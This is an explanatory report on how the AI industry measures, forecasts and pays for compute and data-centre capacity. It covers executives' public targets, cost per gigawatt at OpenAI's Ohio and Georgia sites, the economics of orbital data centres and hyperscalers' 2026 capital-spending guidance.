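# Industry expectations for AI compute scaling and data-centre buildout

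## How AI computing power is measured and who forecasts it

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The biggest data centres that house these chips each use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. Companies therefore have to decide now how much compute they will want in 2028 or 2030, and they publish many of these expectations. Investors, grid planners, governments and AI forecasters rely on the published figures, although most of the companies that provide them benefit if others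 believe them.

### Why developers want more compute

AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable models, need compute first for training, the long calculation that produces a model. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and the compute it requires grows with every question asked. Staff also use compute for research, testing new methods on many smaller training runs before they risk a large one. When OpenAI (2026) announced its largest site, in Ohio, it cited both the training of frontier models and growing demand for its products. These uses compete for the same chips. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the "hard decisions on what models we actually train, what products we actually scale".

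The belief that bigger training runs will be worthwhile rests largely on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's error to the compute used to train it. OpenAI researchers published an influential version for language models in 2020. In simplified form it is L = (C₀/C)^b, where L is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, C is the training compute, and C₀ and b are constants. They found b to be about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the error by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times by about 21 per cent. These reductions are small, but the relationship held over many orders of magnitude of compute, and small drops in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. The formula assumes a fixed training method, although better methods reach the same error with less compute. It also leaves out what customers will pay, so a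 company cannot use it alone to work out how many data centres to build.

### Units and conversions

The smallest unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Engineers rate a chip by its operations per second, and multiplying that speed by the running time gives the total.

Because chips differ widely in speed, forecasters measure computing power in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that Microsoft's operating data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia, has 769,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.52 × 10²¹ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100-equivalent. If the whole site worked on one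 training run for 100 days at 40 per cent of its peak speed (chips spend a lot of time waiting for data), the run would total roughly 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or about half that in 16-bit arithmetic.

Companies more often give the size of a data centre in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes use. Power is easier for outsiders to check than chip counts, since it shows up in utility contracts, permits and cooling equipment, but the word covers several different quantities. Epoch AI distinguishes the power of the GPUs alone, of the servers that contain them, of all the IT equipment, and of the whole facility, which includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To get from the first to the last, Epoch AI uses this formula:

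Facility power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The factor of 1.82 accounts for processors, storage and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's power to the power of its IT equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it needs about 1,270 watts of IT power and, at a PUE of 1.3, about 1,660 watts of facility power. A 1 GW facility could hold about 600,000 H100s.

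The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, which is consistent with a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.3. Epoch AI's model of running costs uses a lower ratio, 1.14, to convert the IT equipment's energy use into the whole site's. The two ratios need not conflict, because a site must have enough cooling for its hottest and busiest hour but seldom runs all of it. A data centre's average power consumption over the year is also typically only 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity.

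The amount of compute per gigawatt also depends on the age of the chips. Fairwater Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents on 636 megawatts (MW) of IT power, or about 1.2 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers a Google site in Nebraska with a mixture of older and newer chips, which now has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 0.8 million per gigawatt. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would more than quadruple while power grew by two thirds, so a forecast in gigawatts alone would miss most of the growth in compute.

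The last unit, dollars, is the least settled. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the building, land, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. The total was nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, since some of that power doesn't reach the servers. In a breakdown that appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, analysts at the research firm Bernstein likewise attributed close to a third of the total to mechanical and electrical systems. Fairwater Atlanta's estimated cost of $24.1 billion works out to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

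All of these are costs of construction and equipment. Epoch AI estimates the annual cost of 1 GW of IT power at about $8.5 billion, which includes the purchase price spread over the life of the assets, plus electricity, staff and taxes. The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if they lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

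### What a gigawatt costs in Ohio and in Georgia

When headlines omit these distinctions, reported costs per gigawatt can differ widely, as they do for OpenAI's two largest announced sites. Before OpenAI signed for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* relayed a cost of at least $500 billion for 10 GW, or at least $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's vice-president of compute strategy, Sachin Katti, put the cost of Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, at more than $30 billion for 3.2 GW, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*. That is a little over $9 billion per gigawatt, less than a fifth of the Ohio figure.

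Part of the difference comes from what the gigawatt figures measure. In March 2026, Newsday (2026) described the Ohio project as a 10 GW data centre with up to 10 GW of new generation beside it. In August, Nvidia (2026) specified at least 10 GW of generation, yielding 8 GW of IT power. TechRepublic's *Nvidia, SB Energy Announce Massive Ohio Data Center for OpenAI* still gave a price of roughly $500 billion, now for up to 8 GW of computing capacity, or about $63 billion per gigawatt. Georgia's 3.2 GW is the electricity that OpenAI is contracting to buy from Georgia Power, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). That electricity has to run the cooling as well as the computers, so at a ratio of total power to IT power of 1.3, it would support about 2.5 GW of IT power.

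Chips make the larger difference, and the Ohio estimate includes them along with labour, power and other inputs. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia estimated that filling the first 4.25 GW once would take about 1.5 million GPUs and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At that rate, one generation of equipment for all 8 GW would cost $280 billion to $375 billion, more than half of the $500 billion headline sum. Nvidia expects several upgrades during OpenAI's 20-year lease, but the headline sum would cover only one generation of equipment.

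There is less evidence that the Georgia figure excludes hardware. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* gives the $30 billion as a construction cost that leaves out the GPUs and other hardware. *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center* (Van Brimmer, 2026) notes that OpenAI provided no detailed breakdown of the $20 billion it has promised the county. Some hardware may count towards that local total, because the local agreement requires $4 billion of investment in each of five phases and its tax formula covers both building and equipment, according to The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). Epoch AI's typical prices still support the exclusion. At those prices, the non-hardware costs of a site with 2.5 GW of IT power would be about $34 billion, close to Katti's figure, and the hardware would add more than $70 billion.

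Adding chips to the Georgia sum at Nvidia's Ohio rate gives a fairer comparison:

| | Ohio | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Headline cost | $500 billion | $30 billion |
| Headline power | 10 GW of generation | 3.2 GW from the grid |
| Headline cost per GW | $50 billion | $9 billion |
| IT power | 8 GW | about 2.5 GW |
| One generation of Nvidia equipment | $280–375 billion, in the headline | $87–116 billion, not in the headline |
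| Cost with chips | $500 billion | $117–146 billion |
| Cost with chips, per GW of IT power | $63 billion | $48–59 billion |

The Georgia column is a rough estimate, but the gap has shrunk from fivefold to between 5 and 30 per cent. New power plants may explain much of the remaining gap. In Ohio, the developer, SB Energy, and its majority owner, SoftBank, are to build the plants and put at least $4.2 billion into the regional grid. In Georgia, the utility supplies the power and OpenAI pays for it over time.

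### Who makes the forecasts, and what they gain

AI developers have good reason to forecast high, because a large figure attracts investors and encourages suppliers to reserve chips and power for them. But the stock market also gives them a reason to forecast lower. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to show prospective shareholders high future profits and little future debt. The Next Web linked this to OpenAI's decisions to pause projects in Britain and Norway and not to enlarge its Texas campus, which OpenAI made while it was planning the Georgia site.

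Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta among them), face a similar dilemma with more money at stake. Ambitious plans reassure cloud customers that they will have capacity, but alarm shareholders who see spending outpace revenue. Lenders can also charge more interest for the risk. Meta paid 7.5 per cent on $12.55 billion of bonds for a data centre in west Texas, half a percentage point more than for a similar project in Louisiana. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators, depend on borrowing to buy their chips, so a low forecast of demand would weaken their case for further loans.

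Chip makers' interest is even clearer. Nvidia says that "compute is revenue" and that a shortage of compute holds back the leading AI developers more than a lack of customers does. That may well be true, and Brockman's remark suggests the same, but Nvidia would have reason to say it even if it weren't. Nvidia values OpenAI's possible purchases through 2030 at roughly $600 billion. Too much optimism can also hurt Nvidia, which could order components for chips that nobody buys and, in Ohio, has guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments.

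Electric utilities also forecast demand from data centres. Regulators in much of the United States let them earn a return on the plants and lines they build, so a high forecast can justify more investment and higher profits. The Current GA reported that Georgia Power sought to attract data centres to raise its earnings and arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and Effingham County's development authority. A utility risks shortages if it forecasts too little demand, but if it forecasts too much, its other customers may have to pay for idle plants. Outside estimators such as Epoch AI have no chips or electricity to sell, but they depend on satellite images, permits and the companies' own disclosures, and can be mistaken.

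### What it costs to be wrong

A speaker's vested interest matters less when being wrong would have serious consequences for them. Statements about future compute fall into six kinds, listed here in order of how serious those consequences are, starting with the least serious.

1. An *aspiration* is a hope or a possibility. Nvidia's suggestion that OpenAI's 12 GW of existing and planned commitments could grow to 16 GW belongs here. Nobody pays if it comes to nothing.
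2. A *target* has a number and usually a date. OpenAI's infrastructure programme, Stargate, began with one: $500 billion and 10 GW. A miss costs some reputation.
3. *Guidance* is a company's official forecast to investors of its own spending or revenue. A miss can bring down the share price, and executives who knowingly mislead investors risk a lawsuit. American law gives considerable protection to forecasts that carry proper warnings, such as the one Nvidia attached to its Ohio announcement.
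4. A *signed contract* creates a duty to pay or deliver, but only on its own conditions. In Ohio, OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.
5. *Money spent* is gone whether or not the demand appears. It may have bought land, or chips that are still waiting for a building.
6. *Working capacity* means accelerators installed, powered and running. At Fairwater Atlanta, by Epoch AI's reckoning, land clearing began in April 2023, half of the present compute was operating by October 2025 and the rest by June 2026.

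A statement's wording alone does not determine which kind it is. In *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025), OpenAI called its $500 billion target a "commitment" and described the 8 GW it could cite by then as "planned capacity". A single project can also involve several kinds of statement. In Ohio, OpenAI has an agreement for about 8 GW of IT power, Nvidia's support covers the first 4.25 GW, and the partners expect only 800 MW to be available in 2028.

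Working chips are the firmest evidence of what companies expect to need, but also the oldest. Those at Fairwater Atlanta reflect a decision that Microsoft and its builder had made by early 2023, so they are little evidence of what either company expects to need in 2030. The evidence for 2030 is mostly targets and conditional contracts.

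## What executives say in public about future computing needs

Executives usually talk about future compute well before their companies sign contracts for it. In essays, interviews and speeches, they look further ahead than most other evidence on the industry's plans does, in one case to 2033. Most of their figures are only aspirations or targets, but they also give reasons that aren't in the contracts.

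### Altman's gigawatt a week

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *Abundant Intelligence* on 23 September 2025 that he wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman*, 2025). He gave no target year. Natural 20's *So Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI just went* includes his caveat that this would be extremely difficult, take years and require innovation in everything from chips to robotics.

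At a gigawatt a week, Altman's factory would produce 52 GW a year and match the 20.4 GW of all the sites in Epoch AI's database in about 20 weeks. If a gigawatt site takes between 1 and 3.6 years to build, OpenAI's builders would need roughly 52 to 190 sites under construction at any moment. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt, a year's output would cost about $1.6 trillion. The journalist Alex Heath reported that same month that Altman had given OpenAI's staff a goal of 250 GW by 2033, roughly half the average electricity consumption of the United States. To meet that goal, the factory would have to be producing a gigawatt a week by early 2029.

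In the essay, Altman justifies the buildout with a guess about its benefits. He wrote that with 10 GW of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that nobody should have to choose between the two. He gave no calculation to show why either would take 10 GW rather than 1 GW or 100 GW.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was more cautious ten months later in an essay with almost the same title, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). "The objective is not to build the most infrastructure," she wrote. OpenAI aimed to have the right capacity at the right time for "credible demand", judged by usage, revenue and customers' commitments, and projects would advance only as they met technical and commercial milestones. The two essays are compatible if demand grows fast enough, but otherwise Friar's criteria would halt the buildout long before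 it reached a gigawatt a week.

### Huang's forecast of world spending

In August 2025 Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until it announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, told investors to expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide by the end of the decade. According to a summary of his remarks by the brokerage site Longport, he considered that sum reasonable for the next five years because the four largest cloud companies had doubled their capital expenditure in two years, to $600 billion, and others around the world were building too.

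It was unclear whether he meant a five-year total or a yearly rate. A five-year total would be a modest forecast, since spending $600 billion a year for five years comes to $3 trillion without any growth. In November 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, spoke of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in annual building by the end of the decade, a far larger forecast.

By August 2026 the modest reading was out of date. According to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Nvidia now expected its five largest American cloud customers to spend $1.3 trillion on AI in 2027, while Morningstar thought the market expected about $1 trillion. If those five held their spending at that level, they would spend $5.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To reach Kress's annual figure by 2030, spending would have to grow by 32 to 45 per cent a year from the 2027 level, or somewhat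 less once other buyers are counted. At those rates, spending would total $8 trillion to $10 trillion over the four years.

At least one outside analyst uses figures in the same range as Nvidia's. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss the consequences of more than $10 trillion of total AI investment by the end of the decade. This lends some support to Nvidia's view, although analysts and Nvidia draw on many of the same suppliers and customers and could all be wrong together.

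*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that after Huang's departure Kress, now also interim chief executive, raised the company's forecast for revenue growth in the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent.

### How much Amodei dares to buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that the industry will grow very fast, but he has also explained in detail why a developer might still hold back. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 GW that year and that the figure was tripling annually, which would take it to about 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. He put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, the 2029 capacity alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, close to Kress's figure.

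Amodei was more cautious about Anthropic's own purchases. The company's annual revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would be $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a confident buyer would order enough compute to match. But Anthropic has to order compute a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. Amodei said that if it committed to spending $1 trillion a year and earned $800 billion, nothing could keep it from going bankrupt. Even fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion, a quarter of its commitment.

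A developer's orders for computing capacity understate the demand it thinks most likely. Anthropic would lose some sales if it bought too little, but buying far too much could destroy the company, so it makes sense to order cautiously. Amodei told a *New York Times* conference in December 2025 that some competitors, which he did not name, were taking too much risk.

Altman said in a July 2026 podcast interview that OpenAI had the same worry in early 2025. The company feared that revenue would not keep up with its purchases of compute, and it started consumer and media products partly to keep the chips in use if sales were slow. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, quotes him as now finding this absurd, because the industry's revenue grew faster than anyone had expected.

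### Google, Meta, SpaceX and Alibaba

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was the bigger risk. In January 2026 he said Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds or more over time. Meta can pay for a large mistake out of its advertising profits. Anthropic had no comparable profits, which probably explains more of the two companies' disagreement about which risk is greater than any difference over how AI will develop.

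Google's leaders talk more about computing capacity than about electricity. Amin Vahdat, who heads its AI infrastructure, told employees in November 2025 that Google had to double its capacity for serving AI every six months and reach a thousandfold increase in four or five years, CNBC reported. Doubling at that rate for five years gives a factor of 1,024. He wanted the increase for much the same cost and energy, so almost all of it would have to come from better chips, models and software. Treating the target as a forecast of electricity demand would overstate that demand by a factor of hundreds. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in February 2026 that shortages of chips and memory were holding back both products and research.

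In July 2025, Elon Musk set his AI company, xAI, a target of 50 million H100-equivalents within five years. That would take about 42 GW of IT power at the ratio of Microsoft's Georgia site, which has 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, though Musk expected later chips to need much less power. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and his forecasts since then have mostly been about computing in orbit.

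Chinese executives disagree about AI spending more than the American debate about a race with China suggests. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, and that he expected the world to invest over $4 trillion in AI within five years. Six months earlier, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had said he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data-centre construction and questioned whether American spending on that scale was necessary.

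| Speaker | Date | Figure | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | August 2025 | $3–4 trillion, world AI infrastructure | by 2030 |
| Kress, Nvidia | November 2025 | $3–4 trillion a year, same measure | 2030 |
| Nvidia | August 2026 | $1.3 trillion, five American customers | 2027 |
| Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | 1 GW of new capacity a week | none |
| Altman, to staff | September 2025 | 250 GW for OpenAI | 2033 |
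| Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 300 GW, whole industry | 2029 |
| Vahdat, Google | November 2025 | 1,000 times the serving capacity | 2029–30 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2026 | tens of GW, later hundreds | 2030, then none |
| Musk, xAI | July 2025 | 50 million H100-equivalents | 2030 |
| Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | 10 times the energy use of 2022 | 2032 |

### The reasons they give

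Executives most often cite user demand as the reason they need more compute, and it is the easiest reason to check. Friar cites more than a billion active users and two million businesses, and says that people send about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. Huang says in Fortune (2026) that AI's output has become "productive and profitable", so a company short of compute is turning away sales. Altman has argued that rationing compute between uses is a mistake and that it is better to "just flood the market" (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

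Use of AI can grow without an equal increase in compute. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80 per cent the day before Friar's essay appeared, so customers would have to buy five times as much of it to keep revenue from it level. She also reported that OpenAI's engineers, with help from one of its models, had cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent, which lets the same budget handle a quarter more work. Executives who forecast rising demand for compute are therefore assuming that lower prices will increase use by more than efficiency reduces the compute each task needs. Most state this assumption openly, but few put numbers on it.

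AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with little supervision, strengthen that bet because every step uses compute. Huang was already arguing in August 2025, according to the data site Voronoi, that reasoning and agentic AI would bring another leap in computing requirements. Friar says agentic work through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, accounts for 99.8 per cent of the text that models generate for the company's own staff each week. Employees of an AI company with easy access to its models are not typical office workers, but the figure shows how completely agents can outweigh ordinary chat once people adopt them.

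Executives disagree about how much compute will go to training and research. Altman said in July 2026 that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of inference revenue would easily pay for training large models. Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel expect the balance to shift back from inference towards training as AI systems begin to improve their successors. Altman also plans to use AI for research. In October 2025 he announced a goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Hassabis says researchers need many chips to test whether a new idea still works at a large scale. Research spending does not bring in revenue directly, so research demand for compute is the hardest for outsiders to estimate from sales and the one a company could cut most quickly.

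Some public statements also reflect a fear of falling behind. Zuckerberg's remark about misspending is one example, and another is a policy paper addressed to the American government, in which OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and the United States none. This fear is a good reason to expect high spending, but only weak evidence that the spending will pay off. A company that builds because its rivals are building adds no independent judgement about demand, so five such companies agreeing on a boom may be little more evidence than one.

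### Robots that build data centres

In October 2026, Altman returned to the idea of a gigawatt factory, now built around robots. He told John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, on a podcast that self-replicating data centres are "within grasp" (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). OpenAI would direct its robotics programme at building them, and AI would control robots that run chip factories, make turbines and solar panels, and put up the buildings (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

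The idea implies that Altman expects labour and manufacturing to limit growth for years. Collison objected that permits and parts were holding up data centres more than labour was. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would end the shortage "over a long period of time". He gave no answer on permits in the part of the exchange that Constantin describes. He also complained that memory manufacturers were refusing to expand despite high prices, because they remembered nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. Cheaper labour wouldn't do much to change their decision, since they are afraid of being left with unsold memory.

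Replication would also have to be fast to make a difference. If each data centre took two years to produce a copy of itself, capacity would grow by about 41 per cent a year. Even a copy every year would only double capacity, whereas Amodei put the industry's annual growth, with human builders, at threefold. And a data centre cannot copy itself unless the robots also reproduce the chip factories, including their lithography machines and ultra-pure chemicals, which are among the hardest things people make. Robots might well speed up construction before then by laying cable or installing racks, which would be useful but is a much smaller claim than self-replication.

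### Data centres in orbit

When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk wrote that the Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term, without hardship for communities and the environment. He estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI compute within two to three years. Satellites in a suitable orbit are in almost constant sunlight and need no land or grid connection. He planned to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, which at 100 kW of computing per tonne would add 100 GW annually.

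Google is also studying orbital data centres, on a slower schedule. It plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 under Project Suncatcher, which it announced in November 2025. Its researchers thought the cost of orbital data centres might be competitive with the energy costs of data centres on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 a kilogram, which they expected in the mid-2030s. In February 2026, Altman called the idea "ridiculous" under present conditions and said orbital data centres would not matter at scale this decade.

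Heat is the best-known difficulty. There is no air or water in space to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds

P = 2εσAT⁴

where P is power in watts, ε is the panel's emissivity (about 0.9 for a good coating), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, A is the panel's area in square metres and T is its temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about 27 °C, each square metre gets rid of roughly 830 watts, so 1 GW needs 1.2 square kilometres of radiator, before allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight would cover nearly 3 square kilometres more. Physics permits all of this, and the radiators shrink by almost half at 350 K, but someone has to build and launch them.

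Weight may be the harder problem. Musk's figure allows 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. One of Nvidia's GB200 server racks weighs about 1,360 kilograms and uses around 120 kilowatts, or about 11 kilograms per kilowatt before adding solar panels, radiators or shielding. Engineers could remove the heavy frames and plumbing used on the ground, but they would have to cut a great deal of weight to fit everything within the allowance. Even at Musk's weight, launching 100 GW a year would require 5,000 flights carrying 200 tonnes each, about 14 a day.

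Radiation and repair are further objections. Google's researchers fired protons at one of its TPUs and found that the memory was the most sensitive part, though it began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose they expected over five years in orbit. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one chip. Chips fail routinely in large clusters, and Altman asked how anyone would fix a broken GPU in space. Large training runs also need very fast links between thousands of chips, so Google's design has satellites flying in formation, some only a few hundred metres apart.

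Free electricity in orbit would save only about 6 per cent of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of computing, which Epoch AI puts at $8.5 billion. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, which would cost around $0.5 billion at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. At the weight Musk gives, launching the gigawatt would cost $2 billion at the price Google hopes for and about $15 billion at roughly today's price for a full Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's largest rocket in regular service. Orbit therefore makes sense mainly to someone who expects to be unable to get land, permits and grid connections at any reasonable price. Musk evidently expects that, while Altman's robots would build turbines and solar panels on the ground. Neither proposal is likely to add much capacity before 2030.

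### Are the remarks just promotion?

Many critics don't take such talk at face value. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches". The timing of the gigawatt essay fits that description, since OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a 10 GW deal the day before and OpenAI announced five new Stargate sites the same day. The plans received considerable publicity. *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) compared their power use with that of New York City and San Diego combined.

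The speakers have business reasons for making these claims. OpenAI's stated ambitions attract investors and suppliers and, if large enough, may discourage rivals from trying to match them. Musk made his claims about computing in orbit while SpaceX, which would sell the launches, was preparing to offer shares to the public. Huang's forecast of the world's spending on AI infrastructure was a forecast of Nvidia's own market. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent, of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter.

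The usual reply is that these companies also spend their own money. Meta is the clearest case, because if Zuckerberg did not believe what he said, he would be wasting his shareholders' profits and a good part of his own fortune. Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases of about fifteen years, starting in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*. Kress said on Nvidia's earnings call that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

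For some of the speakers, spending is weaker evidence for their forecasts than it looks. Nvidia took on leases so that customers with thin finances could keep buying its chips, which makes the leases partly a sales expense, and it expects to pass them on to other companies. OpenAI's money comes largely from investors, lenders and partners. Spending also proves only that a speaker believes a forecast, not that the forecast is right. The memory makers that Altman complains about once nearly went bankrupt after spending their own money on factories.

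Remarks that run against the speaker's interest are more persuasive, because an executive who only wanted to promote the company would not make them. Altman said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and in the same conversation predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. It was odd for Amodei to bring up bankruptcy while raising capital, although doing so also made Anthropic look more prudent than its competitors.

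Some forecasts can also be checked quickly. Huang told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia had never before given guidance a year in advance, Fortune (2026) reported. The company forecast 70 per cent growth, far above the 44 per cent that analysts expected, and investors will know by early 2028 whether it met that forecast. Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week cannot be checked this way because he set no date for it.

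## What company accounts and spending guidance show

A listed company usually tells investors how much it expects to spend in the current year, then reports every three months how much it has spent so far. The most closely watched figures come from the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In October 2026 these four expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion over the calendar year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them.

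### Guidance and the law

Companies usually give guidance on the earnings call, a conference call they hold with analysts on the day they publish quarterly results. The finance chief gives a figure or a range for capital expenditure (capex) and can revise it on the next call. No law requires companies to give guidance, but analysts base their valuations on it.

A lawsuit over a dishonest call would usually rest on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. The rule prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A shareholder who sues must prove, among other things, that the statement was false, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused a loss. The SEC can also sue, and it doesn't need to show that anyone lost money.

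Forecasts get much more protection. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" for listed companies' forward-looking statements, including projections of capital expenditures. A shareholder's suit fails if the company identified the statement as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also fails if the shareholder cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Because either defence is enough, some appeals courts have held that good warnings protect even a forecast the speaker did not believe.

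A company can refer listeners on a call to a written list of risks instead of reading it out, as Microsoft (2026) did with its SEC filings at the start of its July call. It also described its forward-looking statements as predictions, warned that results could differ materially and disclaimed any duty to update the statements.

The safe harbor does not bind the SEC, and it does not cover financial statements, initial public offerings such as Anthropic's, or claims about the present. If Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, forecasts $170 billion of spending and the company spends $150 billion, shareholders will struggle to sue. She takes a greater legal risk when she says that customers already want more capacity than Microsoft has. Companies probably keep their capex guidance honest less because of the law than because everyone can compare it with the accounts a few months later.

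### The figures for 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' guidance and spending each quarter. Its January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance | Third-quarter spending | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
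| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | about +30% |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | over $210 billion | +84% |

The four companies spent 84 per cent as much in three months as they had in the whole of 2024. Google's figure agrees with the $51,355 million that its parent company, Alphabet, recorded in its accounts for purchases of property and equipment.

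The companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. Google needs $63 billion to $73 billion of that to reach its guidance, Meta needs $49 billion to $59 billion, and Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion. Amazon would have about $43 billion left, little more than half of what it spent in the third quarter. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases, which may explain part of the mismatch. Unless this difference accounts for the mismatch, Amazon will have to cut its spending sharply or exceed its guidance.

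### Why Microsoft's figure fell

Microsoft has lowered its spending forecast twice, for unrelated reasons. It had expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *微软电话会：预计本财季Azure收入增长高达50%，2026年资本开支略下调*. In July Hood announced that the company would assume its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15, which changed how it classifies leases. American accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of a building's life as a finance lease, much like a purchase, and companies usually set the threshold at 75 per cent. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year one. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases but not other leases, so the same building at the same rent could drop out of the total. Hood said investment plans were otherwise unchanged, and the forecast fell to $175 billion.

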